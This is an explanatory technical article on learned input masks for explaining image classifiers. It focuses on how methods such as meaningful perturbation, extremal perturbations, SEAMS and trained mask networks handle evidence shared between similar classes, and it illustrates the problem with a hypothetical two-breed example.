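# Learned input masks for separating the evidence of similar classes in image classifiers

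## Class scores, input masks and entangled classes

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into classes, such as "basenji" or "chocolate sauce", by giving each class a score. A learned input mask is an array with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel of an image. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it. An optimisation procedure sets the values to replace most of the image while preserving the classifier's score for one chosen class. The remaining pixels may be the part of the image that produced the score.

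Researchers use such masks to check whether a classifier responds to an object or to something that accompanies it. The masks become hard to interpret when several classes depend on the same pixels. For example, a dog's body raises the scores of many breeds at once, so it is unclear whether the body belongs in the mask for any one of them. Relevant work is spread across research on mask-based explanation, contrastive explanation (why this class and not that one) and explanations that leak the answer they are meant to explain, but no single paper defines the problem.

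### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters a classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. A neural network transforms the grid layer by layer. Near the end, a convolutional network holds a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, write out the simplest form of the last step. The network averages each feature map over all positions, multiplies each average by a weight specific to the class, and adds up the products together with a constant:

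logit(k) = w(1,k) × F(1) + w(2,k) × F(2) + … + w(N,k) × F(N) + b(k)

F(i) is the average of the i-th feature map, w(i,k) is its weight for class k, and b(k) is the constant for that class. The result is the logit, the classifier's raw output for a class, which can be any positive or negative number. All classes use the same N feature maps and differ only in their weights and constants.

Most single-label classifiers then convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

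probability(k) = exp(logit(k)) / sum of exp(logit(j)) over all classes j

The probabilities sum to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if others fall. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a paper mainly about language models, includes an experiment in which a standard vision network received a photograph of a dog and a cat. The logit was 8.14 for "basenji" and 7.59 for "Siamese cat". This gap of 0.55 makes the basenji about 1.7 times as probable as the cat, and the ratio would be the same if the logits were 1.14 and 0.59. Oh and Noh point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the probabilities.

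Softmax suits tasks in which each image has one correct class. A street scene may contain a bus, a cyclist and a dog, and a multi-label classifier must be able to report all three. It passes each logit through a separate sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)), so raising one class's logit does not lower the scores of the others. The sigmoid turns a logit of 0 into 0.5 and a logit of 4 into 0.98.

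The choice between sigmoids and softmax matters for similar classes. In *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on single-label photographs from the MS COCO collection, once with sigmoids and once with softmax, each with its usual training loss. The two versions classified equally well with all 80 classes, but the sigmoid version did worse with only five hoofed animals, including cow and horse. They also compared class activation maps, heat maps that weight the feature maps by a class's own weights, with the true positions of the objects. The softmax maps fitted better, especially for the hoofed animals. They argue that the sigmoid loss for one class does not penalise activation for another, so a pixel can respond to both. They call these toy experiments, and the output function and the loss change together,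 but the results suggest that how much evidence two similar classes share depends partly on how the classifier was trained.

The class score is the number that a mask has to preserve. It can be a logit, a probability or a margin (the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of a rival), and the choice affects which pixels the mask keeps.

### Masking an image

With m for the mask, the masked image is, pixel by pixel:

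masked image = m × image + (1 − m) × fill

The original pixel remains where m is 1, the fill replaces it where m is 0, and the two mix equally where m is 0.5. Intermediate values let an optimiser adjust the mask in small steps. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used this formula with a constant colour and with random noise as the fill, and blurred the image as a third option.

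A network needs a number at every position, so removing a pixel always means replacing it with another value. This fill, which can be a constant, a blur, noise or generated content, therefore affects what the mask measures. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same formula in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and insist that a result is meaningful only relative to the reference that replaces the missing features.

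Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that three choices determine each of 26 explanation methods: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses, and how it summarises the features' influence. For an input mask, these choices are the fill, the class score and the rule for selecting pixels. Two masks of the same photograph can therefore differ even when the classifier is the same.

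### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Fong and Vedaldi describe two ways of using a mask. In their preservation game, the optimiser searches for sufficient evidence, the smallest part of the image that keeps the class score high when the fill covers everything else. In the deletion game, it searches for necessary evidence, the smallest part whose removal makes the score drop sharply.

Features can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. In a photograph of two dogs of the same breed, either dog may be sufficient for the breed and neither may be necessary, because the other one remains. More generally, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) explains that a set of features can preserve the prediction while other important features lie outside it. The paper defines both properties numerically. A set is sufficient, within a tolerance, if keeping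 it and averaging over replacements for everything else gives nearly the original prediction. It is necessary if replacing it brings the prediction close to the baseline, the average prediction when none of the original input remains.

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) start from the winning class instead of the size of the score. In their basic definitions, a set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still returns the original class when all other pixels are masked, and necessary if masking the set changes the class. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset qualifies. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies these definitions to medical images.

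Preserving a classifier's original score can take much more of the image than preserving its class. Kelly and Chockler report a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, classified as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Matching the original confidence took 82% of the image. Across three networks and three datasets, the sets their software found that were sufficient for the class covered about 4% of the image on average, while those that reproduced the original confidence covered about 53%. Similarly, the top 2% of the mask for the basenji photograph in *Matryoshka attribution* was enough to make "basenji" the leading class. However, this is only one image, and the fill was an image almost exactly neutral between the two classes, so a small change could decide the outcome.

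Adding pixels to a mask that is sufficient for one class can change the classifier's answer. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that ResNet50 classified as a ladybug. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the class changed to a young newt, and with the whole photograph it was a ladybug again.

### Three sources of entanglement

Photographs of trains usually show tracks, so a classifier can learn to treat tracks as evidence for "train". If the classifier also has a class for tracks, the same pixels raise both scores. Fong and Vedaldi found a similar association when they computed a mask for "chocolate sauce". They expected the mask to fall on a jar full of sauce, but it fell on a spoon. When they obscured the objects by hand, covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar did. They suggest that the training images for this class contain more spoons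 than jars. This seemed true of the images they looked at, but they did not count the spoons and jars.

Co-occurrence also causes problems when each object has its own label. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) lists "inter-class blurring" among the failures of activation maps, meaning that the map for one class highlights pixels that belong to another. The classes in that paper are types of lesion in brain scans.

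Other classes overlap because they look alike. In one of the photographs that Kelly and Chockler analysed, ResNet50 recognised a colobus monkey. Masking the pixels of the complete explanation, which included the muzzle, changed the output to "guenon", another kind of monkey. ResNet50 could still recognise a monkey from the rest of the picture, but it needed the masked pixels to identify a colobus. This kind of overlap is harder to remove than the overlap between trains and tracks. Photographs of trains in workshops or on lorries would weaken the link between trains and tracks, but any collection of photographs of two similar breeds will show their similar bodies.

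A third source is the network itself. Because every logit is a weighted sum of the same feature maps, any feature with positive weights for two classes raises both logits, whether or not a person would see a resemblance between the classes. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) measured how close the internal representations of images from the same class were during training, compared with those of images from different classes. They did this in the last block of a residual network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. After an early drop in entanglement, the classes moved closer together in the block's lower layers and further apart in its output layer. They took this as a sign that the lower layers find features common to several classes.

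*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) describes a comparable pattern in a different type of network, using 100 images from ten classes, including several dog breeds, balloons, mosques and speedboats. The classes largely overlapped in the early layers, and distinct clusters began to form only around the ninth or tenth of twelve layers. Both studies measure how close representations are to each other. Their results make shared features plausible, but neither study shows that a given patch of pixels raises two particular class scores.

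These sources overlap, since two breeds that look alike will probably also share internal features. A mask computed from the class score alone cannot show which source is responsible.

The word "entanglement" has no agreed definition in this area. Frosst and colleagues use it for the closeness of class representations. In that sense it is not a defect, since average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 89.71% to 89.90%, when they trained networks to increase it in the hidden layers. Chen and colleagues write of pixel responses "disentangled" into different classes, which is closer to the problem of masks. Because a mask changes pixels and its effect is measured in class scores, the most useful definition connects pixels to scores. From here on, two classes are entangled, for a given classifier and image, when the same input features raise the scores of both. Image content that raises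 both scores is shared evidence, and content that raises the chosen class's score more than its rival's is distinguishing evidence.

### The two-breed example

The following example is hypothetical and uses invented numbers. A classifier has three classes: dog breeds A and B, and an unrelated class C. It receives a photograph of a breed A dog, and each region of the photograph adds a fixed amount to each logit.

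| Region | Share of image | Added to A | Added to B | Added to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 30% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Facial mark | 5% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full image | 100% | 6 | 4 | 0 |

A removed region contributes 0, which assumes a perfectly neutral fill. The contributions also add up without interacting, unlike those in the ladybug photograph. For the full image, the exponentials of the three logits are about 403.4, 54.6 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.879 for A, 0.119 for B and 0.002 for C.

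The body is shared evidence and the facial mark is distinguishing evidence. If only the facial mark stays visible, the logits are 2, 0 and 0, and A still leads with a probability of 0.787. The mark covers 5% of the image, so that 5% is enough to identify breed A if the only criterion is which class scores highest. If only the mark is hidden, A and B tie at 0.495 each.

But the body supplies four of the six points in A's logit. Removing the facial mark alone leaves the logit at 4, and it falls to 0, its baseline when the fill covers everything, only when the body is removed too. A definition of necessity based on that baseline therefore requires both regions when applied to the logit. The probabilities don't determine whether a mask for A should include the body, because they would be the same if the body added nothing to the logits of A and B and instead subtracted 4 from C's.

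## Optimising a mask for one image and one class

Whether a mask for breed A should include the dog's body depends on the objective, the number that the procedure minimises or maximises. Each method below applies an objective to one photograph and one class, and leaves the classifier unchanged. At each step, the program builds the masked image, runs the classifier on it and calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each mask value would affect the objective. It then shifts all the values slightly in the direction that improves the objective. After some hundreds or thousands of steps, the program outputs the current mask.

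### Meaningful perturbation

Fong and Vedaldi's method, which later papers call meaningful perturbation, takes as input an image, a classifier and a target class. In the deletion game it minimises

size weight × sum of (1 − m) + score(masked image)

where the sum runs over all the values of the mask. This sum is the L1 penalty, and it measures how much of the image the mask removes. In the preservation game the penalty applies to what the mask keeps, and the score has a minus sign because it should stay high:

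size weight × sum of m − score(masked image)

In the photograph of two dogs of the same breed, a deletion mask has to hide both dogs, while a preservation mask can show only one. Fong and Vedaldi used the deletion game by default, but they describe several of the resulting regions, such as the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck, as minimally sufficient. Deletion doesn't test sufficiency, because the classifier never receives the region on its own.

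Minimising the deletion formula directly tends to produce artefacts, patterns that disrupt the classifier's prediction without removing the object. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another added sharp edges to the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. In both cases GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, no longer recognised the image. Replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise causes artefacts more easily than blurring them, because it creates strong contrasts.

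Fong and Vedaldi made three changes to suppress such patterns. The optimiser works on a coarse grid of 28 × 28 values, which the program enlarges eight times and blurs to cover the image. At each step the program also shifts the image relative to the mask by a few pixels at random, so that a mask can't depend on exact alignment. This is the jitter. Finally, a total-variation term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. The full objective is:

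size weight × sum of (1 − m) + smoothness weight × sum of (differences between neighbours)^3 + average score over random shifts

Because the term raises each change to the power of 3, a sudden change from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but the same change in ten steps of 0.1 adds only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. The term therefore favours soft edges and heavily penalises fine detail. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks failed to pick out very small objects, and they blame the size and smoothness penalties.

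Soft edges also leave it unclear which pixels the mask has selected. With the blur fill, a mask value sets the strength of the blur at that pixel, so a value of 0.5 means a milder blur. Getting a definite region requires thresholding the mask afterwards, which changes the result. Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, measured this effect on images from 18 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The soft deletion masks lowered the class probability by 99.7% on average, and the thresholded versions by 97.7%. After 300 ordinary optimisation steps, they ran another 150 with an added term that sums m × (1 − m) over the mask, which is zero for values of 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. The resulting masks were nearly binary and lowered the probability by 99.96%. The differences are small, but they show that it is better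 to optimise a binary mask than to threshold a soft one.

### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected to the weighted sum itself. Class score, mask area and smoothness have no common unit, so the weights between them have no clear meaning. Suppose that one preservation mask keeps 10% of an image with a score of 0.8, and another keeps 20% with a score of 0.9. With a size weight of 0.5 per whole image, the larger mask has the higher total, 0.80 against 0.75. With a weight of 2, the smaller mask does, 0.6 against 0.5, even though the classifier is the same. The weights do vary in practice. For their first 300 steps, Godi and colleagues report a size weight of 0.01 and a smoothness weight of 0.0001, the reverse of the original method's values.

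Fong and colleagues fix the area in advance and look for the mask of that area with the highest score. To enforce the area, the program sorts all the mask values from smallest to largest and compares the sorted list with a template. For an area of 20%, the first 80% of the template's entries are 0 and the rest are 1. The objective, which the optimiser maximises, is:

score(masked image) − λ × sum of squared differences between the sorted values and the template

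In an image of ten pixels, the template for 20% has eight zeros and two ones. A mask with the value 0.2 everywhere has the right total, but its sum of squared differences from the template is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. For a mask with two ones and eight zeros, the sum is 0 wherever the ones are. The comparison therefore fixes the area and makes the mask binary, while the class score determines the position.

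The formula still contains a weight, λ, which Fong and colleagues start at 300 and double twice during the run. They argue that once λ is large enough to enforce the area constraint almost exactly, its value has little effect on the resulting mask.

Fong and colleagues control smoothness through the way they construct the mask, so they don't need a smoothness penalty. The optimiser again works on a coarse grid, and each grid value spreads to nearby pixels through a kernel, a weighting that is highest at the centre and fades with distance. Each pixel takes the largest product of a grid value and its kernel weight. This keeps a 1 at 1, whereas ordinary smoothing would average it with its neighbours and the mask would no longer be binary. It also prevents the mask from changing faster than the kernel does. Because an exact maximum would pass the gradient back to only one grid value, they use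 a softened version, a weighted average in which the largest values dominate.

The last step is a search over areas. Fong and colleagues compute a separate mask for each of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, and report the smallest area whose score reaches a threshold, usually the logit for the full image. In the two-breed example, breed A's logit for the full image is 6, and reaching it takes both the body and the facial mark, which together cover 35% of the image. The smallest listed area that fits both is 40%, so the reported mask would include the shared evidence.

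The smaller masks in the series show which evidence the optimiser selects first. At 5%, the masks for real photographs selected the fretboard of a banjo and the tusk of an elephant, and Fong and colleagues call such parts the most discriminative. However, the order depends on how much each pixel adds to the logit of the chosen class, not on the logits of rival classes. In the two-breed example, the facial mark comes before the body because it adds 2 points in 5% of the image, while the body adds 4 points in 30%. If the body added its 4 points in a patch as small as the mark, the optimiser would select the body first, even though both breeds share it.

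Fong and colleagues also tested whether a larger mask always scores at least as high as a smaller one, up to the reported area. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. They also conclude that no mask smaller than the reported one can reach the threshold. That is true of an ideal search, but gradient steps don't guarantee the best mask for a given area, and the search skips the areas between those on the list.

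### Integrated gradients and iGOS++

A gradient search can stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves even though a very different mask would be better. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduced I-GOS to reduce this risk in the deletion game. The fill alone gives the class a score near zero, so the direction from the image towards the fill is a useful guide. I-GOS applies the mask to several blends of the image and the fill, and combines their gradients into one step. Each step takes a lot of computation, so I-GOS also searches for a good step length each time.

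*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021), a review from the group that developed I-GOS, reports that the method often broke up an important feature without covering all of it. Deleting a few pixels then made the classifier fail, but the classifier also could not recognise the class from the selected pixels alone. The successor, iGOS++, adds a preservation term, so that the score must fall when the selected region is removed and stay high when only that region is visible. Fong and colleagues describe a similar hybrid game, which subtracts the score outside the mask from the score inside it.

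Two further changes allow iGOS++ to work at full image resolution, where artefacts are easier to find because there are more values to adjust. It adds fresh random noise to the image at each step of the blending. It also weakens the total-variation penalty at edges in the photograph, so the mask can change sharply at an object's outline but not within an area of one colour.

According to Li, the preservation term improved results on the insertion test, which adds pixels to a blurred image in the order given by the mask and records the class probability. Full-resolution masks scored 72%, against 59% for earlier methods. Some improvement was expected, because iGOS++ optimises much the same quantity as the test measures. An application to chest X-rays gives more independent support. Masks from iGOS++ sometimes fell on printed characters in the corner of the image, and the group confirmed that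 the network could classify some patients as having COVID-19 from the characters alone. A coarser heat map had highlighted only the chest. After the group removed the characters from the data, classifiers performed better on new images.

### SEAMS

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) returns to pure preservation with a method called SEAMS. SEAMS takes an image, a frozen model and an output to preserve, which can be the softmax probability of one class or a vector of several hundred numbers that the model uses to represent the image internally. It calculates this output once for the unmasked image and stores it as the reference.

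The mask has full resolution, so a standard image of 224 × 224 pixels needs 50,176 values. The optimiser adjusts one unrestricted number per pixel, r. Trędowicz and colleagues call these numbers logits, but they are separate from the classifier's logits. Three operations turn them into a mask:

u = log(1 + exp(r))

v = α × u / average of u over all pixels

m = v, or 1 where v is greater than 1

The first operation, called softplus, makes every number positive. The second scales the numbers so that their average is α, the budget. The last clips them at 1. Because the scaling fixes the average, one pixel's mask value can rise only if others fall. Suppose four pixels have u values of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the budget is 0.25. The average u is 3, so the mask values are 0.75, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. If the first u rises to 17, the average becomes 5 and the mask values are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Further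 increases bring the mask close to 1, 0, 0 and 0. This is why SEAMS masks usually end up nearly binary without a term that forces them to.

The budget is a learned number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.25, and r starts at 0 for every pixel, so the first mask is 0.25 everywhere.

The program then builds a composite from three images:

composite = m × image + d × distractor + (1 − m − d) × blurred image

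where d is the smaller of 1 − m and α. The distractor is a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph, which the program rotates, flips, swirls, recolours and partly covers with grey rectangles. It is there to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. At the first step, every pixel is one quarter original, one quarter distractor and one half blur.

The distractor fades as the budget shrinks, because α limits its share. In a test on ten images with a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), the average final budget for a class probability was 0.017. At that budget, a pixel with a mask value of 0 is less than 2% distractor, and the rest is blur. For compact class masks, the three-way composite is close to an ordinary blur by the end of the run, so the distractor's protection must come mainly from the early steps.

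Before the composite reaches the model, the program crops, rotates, flips, blurs or recolours it at random. The loss, which the optimiser minimises, is:

average of (output for altered composite − reference)² + 2 × α

When the output is a vector, the first term is the squared distance between the two vectors. The reference always comes from the unaltered photograph, so the visible pixels have to reproduce the original output under many small changes of position and colour. At each step, the program draws four new distractors and four blurred images, averages the four errors, adds the budget penalty and updates the pixel numbers and α. The program returns the final mask and its budget.

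The three methods have the following standard settings:

| | Meaningful perturbation | Extremal perturbations | SEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output used | Softmax probability | Logit | Softmax probability or internal vector |
| Control of size | L1 penalty, weight 0.0001 | Six fixed areas | Learned budget, weight 2 |
| Control of smoothness | Coarse grid; total variation, weight 0.01 | Coarse grid with softened maximum | No separate term |
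| Starting mask | Circle in the centre | Everything visible | 0.25 everywhere |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.1 | Gradient descent, momentum 0.9 | Adam, learning rates 0.05 (pixels) and 0.01 (budget) |
| Steps | 300 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

Adam is a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value. For their benchmark, Trędowicz and colleagues reduced the steps to 500, computed three masks per image and took the median at each pixel. This required 6,000 passes through the model and took 49.4 seconds per image on an RTX 3080 graphics card. Extremal perturbations took 40.4 seconds with the same number of passes, and iGOS++ took 21.7 seconds with slightly fewer. The full 2,000 steps took about 40 seconds per image on a newer card that processed several images together. Fifty steps took 4.9 seconds, which is still slower than simpler heat maps, which needed about one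 second.

### Matching the original output or maximising a score

The preservation game and extremal perturbations both maximise the class score. The masked image can score higher than the full photograph, because the photograph may contain evidence against the class. In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, about 15% of a picture of a porcupine scored higher for "porcupine" than the whole picture did. Fong and Vedaldi found that blurring the rear bumper of a truck raised the score for the truck's class from 0.717 to 0.850. Maximising the score therefore favours masks that hide whatever supports a rival class, and the visible part can look more typical of the chosen class than the original image does.

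SEAMS penalises a score that is too high as much as one that is too low. If the classifier gave a class a probability of 0.6, a mask that raises it to 0.9 has the same error as one that lowers it to 0.3. A squared error also works for an internal vector, which has no single direction to maximise.

However, matching one number doesn't mean restoring all the evidence behind it. In the two-breed example, assume that a mask keeps or removes each region whole, that the fill is neutral and that the random alterations have no effect. With SEAMS's weight of 2, the losses are:

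| Visible regions | Budget | Loss when matching the probability of A | Loss when matching the logit of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial mark | 5% | 0.008 + 0.10 = 0.11 | 16 + 0.10 = 16.10 |
| Body and facial mark | 35% | 0 + 0.70 = 0.70 | 0 + 0.70 = 0.70 |

The facial mark alone gives A a probability of 0.787, close enough to the original 0.879 that adding the body isn't worth the extra budget. For the logit, leaving out the body gives an error of 4 points, or 16 after squaring, so the mask has to include it. The same method therefore excludes the shared evidence when it preserves the probability and includes it when it preserves the logit. Trędowicz and colleagues used the probability for their class masks. They didn't test logits, although their formula allows them.

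Part of the contrast comes from scale, since a squared error in probability can't exceed 1 while a squared error in a logit can be much larger. Trędowicz and colleagues keep the weight at 2 for every model and every output. The balance between error and size therefore changes with the units of the output, reintroducing the problem that Fong and colleagues wanted to remove.

### Local optima, settings and alternative masks

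Li's group measured how much gradient methods can miss by comparing them with beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising candidates and extends them step by step. The group divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 × 7 patches and looked for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the original confidence. For about 80% of the photographs, beam search found such a set covering no more than 20% of the image. It did clearly better than I-GOS, which uses integrated gradients to avoid local optima. The comparison applies to coarse masks. Full-resolution masks can't be checked this way because searching through combinations of 50,176 separate pixels is impractical, but there is little reason to think that the larger problem is easier.

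The starting mask influences the final mask. Fong and Vedaldi begin with the smallest circle in the centre of the image that suppresses the score by 99%. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) note in *SAM* that this choice strongly biases the result towards a certain type of explanation. When they replaced the circle with random starting values, the masks changed with the random seed.

They also varied the blur and the number of steps for 1,735 images and four networks. With a stronger blur, the masks became noisier and sparser for an ordinary ResNet, but smoother and more compact for a version of the same network trained to resist small adversarial changes. The number of steps had the largest effect on accuracy, changing the average insertion score 74 times as much as the random seed did. The blur changed it 16.6 times as much as the seed. These ratios understate how much the seed can affect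 a single mask, because random differences between masks largely cancel out when the scores are averaged over so many images.

SEAMS is sensitive to its settings too. Trędowicz and colleagues report that longer runs produce sparser masks, so the stopping point partly determines which pixels appear. The masks also depend on the blur around them. For a photograph of a spaniel, the selected pixels gave a probability of 0.93 on a blurred background but only 0.34 on plain grey. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that a SEAMS mask is sufficient only with the background that fills the rest of the image.

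The last difficulty is that an image can have several good masks, which better optimisation wouldn't change. Li's group found more than one sufficient set of patches for about 30% of the ImageNet photographs, even though they counted sets as different only if they shared at most one patch. In a picture of a school bus, the network could recognise the bus from a small region alone, but it remained confident when that region was missing.

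The same thing happens with SEAMS when an image contains many similar objects, such as strawberries or rows of monitors. The mask selects one or a few of them. Trędowicz and colleagues consider this correct, since one strawberry is enough to preserve the output. But the other strawberries may preserve it just as well, and the mask doesn't distinguish them from the background.

Repeated runs give an idea of how much the choice varies. Trędowicz and colleagues computed class masks with five random seeds and compared them in pairs. In both networks they tested, the overlap between two masks was about 0.6 of the area they covered together. If the two masks are the same size, about a quarter of the pixels in each are missing from the other. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a mask is the only good one, because every run starts from the same uniform mask, which may lead them to the same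 solution.

A pixel's absence from a preservation mask is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. Li's group tested whether people understand a network better when they see the alternative sufficient regions. Participants predicted how a network would respond to partly covered images that had several sufficient regions. Their accuracy averaged 57%, and a single heat map made no significant difference. Accuracy rose to 86% when participants saw a diagram of several sufficient regions and the effects of removing patches from them, although they needed about 70% more time.

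## Training a network to predict a mask for every class

Optimising a mask takes tens of seconds and has to be repeated for every image. Researchers can instead train a second network on many images, with a similar objective, to produce a mask in a single pass. The classifier's weights stay fixed during training, but gradients still pass through the classifier to the mask network.

Predicting masks with a trained network is fast, but the mask for one photograph then also depends on the other photographs in the training set and on their labels. When classes are entangled, it can be hard to tell whether a mask reflects the classifier or how the network that predicted it was trained.

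### A class selector and fake labels

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a network that takes two inputs, an image and a class selector. The selector is the number of the class that the mask should explain. A frozen ResNet-50 first turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors. The selector picks out a learned vector for the class, and a feature filter compares the two at every position of the grid:

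filtered features = features × sigmoid(features · class vector)

The dot product is large where the features match the class, so the sigmoid is close to 1 and the features pass through. Elsewhere the sigmoid is close to 0 and suppresses them. Further layers enlarge the result, adding detail from finer feature maps, until the mask has a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction.

For a class that is present, training minimises

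10 × total variation + 0.001 × average of m − log p(masked image) + 5 × p(complement)^0.3

where p is the softmax probability of the selected class. The complement is the image under the mask 1 − m, which shows only what the mask leaves out. The third term rewards sufficient evidence, and the fourth penalises evidence left outside. The power of 0.3 makes even weak leftovers expensive. A probability of 0.01 in the complement adds 1.26 to the loss, whereas without the power it would add 0.05. The fill is a blurred copy of the image half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so the network can't adapt to a single kind of fill.

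When Dabkowski and Gal supplied only correct labels, the network learned to ignore the class selector and always marked the dominant object. This is unsurprising, because the dominant object in an ImageNet photograph is usually the labelled one. They therefore supplied a fake class in 30% of the training examples and applied only the area penalty to them. An empty mask gives the lowest loss for a fake class, and the network can reach that loss only by using the selector. In their examples, the trained network produced no mask for "Irish setter" on a photograph without an Irish setter, and its mask for "desk" left out a cat.

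These examples involve classes that look nothing like the objects in the picture. Similar breeds are harder, and fake labels rarely cover them directly. The training set had 250,000 images in 1,000 classes, or about 250 per class. If the program picks fake classes uniformly at random, a photograph of breed A receives breed B as its fake class with a probability of 0.3/999. That pairing would occur less than once in ten passes through the data, so the mask the network produces for breed B on a breed A dog would depend mostly on how it generalises from other pairs.

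Dabkowski and Gal trained separate mask networks for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Each mask network can process more than a hundred images per second. They tested the masks by drawing a box around each one and comparing it with a hand-drawn box around the object. For GoogLeNet, 36.9% of the boxes missed the target, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre of the image.

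This shows that the network finds objects well, but a classifier may use only part of an object or something beside it. All three mask networks also contained the same ResNet-50 encoder, which could be part of the reason the masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the mask network may have its own biases.

### The Explainer

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, removed the selector. Their network, the Explainer, outputs a mask for every class at once. For VOC-2007, a collection of photographs that often have several labels each, it outputs 20 masks, one for each class. Every mask value passes through its own sigmoid, so the masks can overlap and don't have to sum to 1. The Explainer uses DeepLabV3, an architecture for outlining objects, but Stalder and colleagues trained it from scratch so that it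 wouldn't use any knowledge from hand-drawn outlines.

During training, the program sorts the masks by the labels of the photograph. If the labels are "person" and "dog", it takes the larger of those two mask values at each pixel and so merges them into a target mask. It merges the other 18 masks in the same way into a non-target mask. The classifier then receives the photograph under the target mask, with black as the fill. The classification loss is the binary cross-entropy:

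loss = −(1/C) × sum over all C classes of: log p(k) if class k has a label, log(1 − p(k)) if it doesn't

Here p(k) is the sigmoid output for class k on the masked image. The loss is low when p(k) is high for every labelled class and low for all others. An entropy term also lowers the loss when the classifier's predictions are uncertain on the image masked with the complement of the target mask. This trains the Explainer to leave little evidence outside the target mask. Further terms penalise the area and roughness of both merged masks and keep the mask of each labelled class within a range of sizes.

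When a photograph is labelled with two entangled classes, such as "person" and "dog", the Explainer could exchange their masks without changing the merged target mask or the classification loss. It therefore has to learn which pixels belong to which class from photographs that contain only one of them. If the two classes always appeared together, there would be no such photographs. Overlap between the masks of labelled classes is also penalised little, because a pixel in both masks counts only once towards the area of the target mask.

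Stalder and colleagues used the Explainer to explain two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For 210 VOC photographs and VGG-16, the Explainer took eight seconds, compared with almost six hours for extremal perturbations. Training took up to 12 hours, so the Explainer saves time overall after roughly 420 photographs. The masks preserved most of the classifiers' performance. With adjusted decision thresholds, VGG-16's F-score, which accounts for both missed classes and false alarms, fell from 74.2% on full VOC images to 72.8% on masked ones. ResNet-50's fell from 78.2% to 73.2%. In a separate test, a mask for one class rarely preserved another class's score.

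### Ground-truth labels or the classifier's predictions

The Explainer's training program uses the photograph's labels, rather than the classifier's predictions, to decide which masks form the target mask. Stalder and colleagues preferred labels because labels also produce masks for objects the classifier misses, and because predictions require a threshold to decide which classes are present.

Suppose a photograph contains a chair, but the classifier gives "chair" a probability of only 0.1. If labels determine the target classes, training rewards a chair mask that raises the chair score. If the classifier's predictions are used instead, the chair mask becomes part of the non-target mask, and training shrinks it. Using labels can reveal the classifier's weak evidence for a chair, but it can also train the Explainer to outline chairs wherever they appear, regardless of how the classifier responds.

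Stalder and colleagues found a few images in which the strongest mask belonged to a class that the classifier didn't rank first. They suggest that the Explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier does. Such a mask doesn't explain the classifier's output, though it would be a good result for an object detector.

False positives also cause problems. If the classifier predicts a bottle where there is none, a user will want to see which pixels were responsible, but the Explainer is trained on the labels, so it learns to leave the bottle mask empty. Stalder and colleagues accept that training on predictions instead may be better for a classifier with many false positives on its training images. Theirs had few, and they assume in general that the classifier performs very well on those images. It performs less well on new images, and VGG-16 missed 36% of the labelled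 classes in the VOC test images, so the masks could often differ from the classifier's predictions.

The network in *P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) also outputs a mask for every class, but the training program applies the mask for the classifier's top prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. It trains the network so that this mask makes the classifier more confident in that prediction. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) likewise uses the predicted label to select the weights for combining the classifier's own feature maps.

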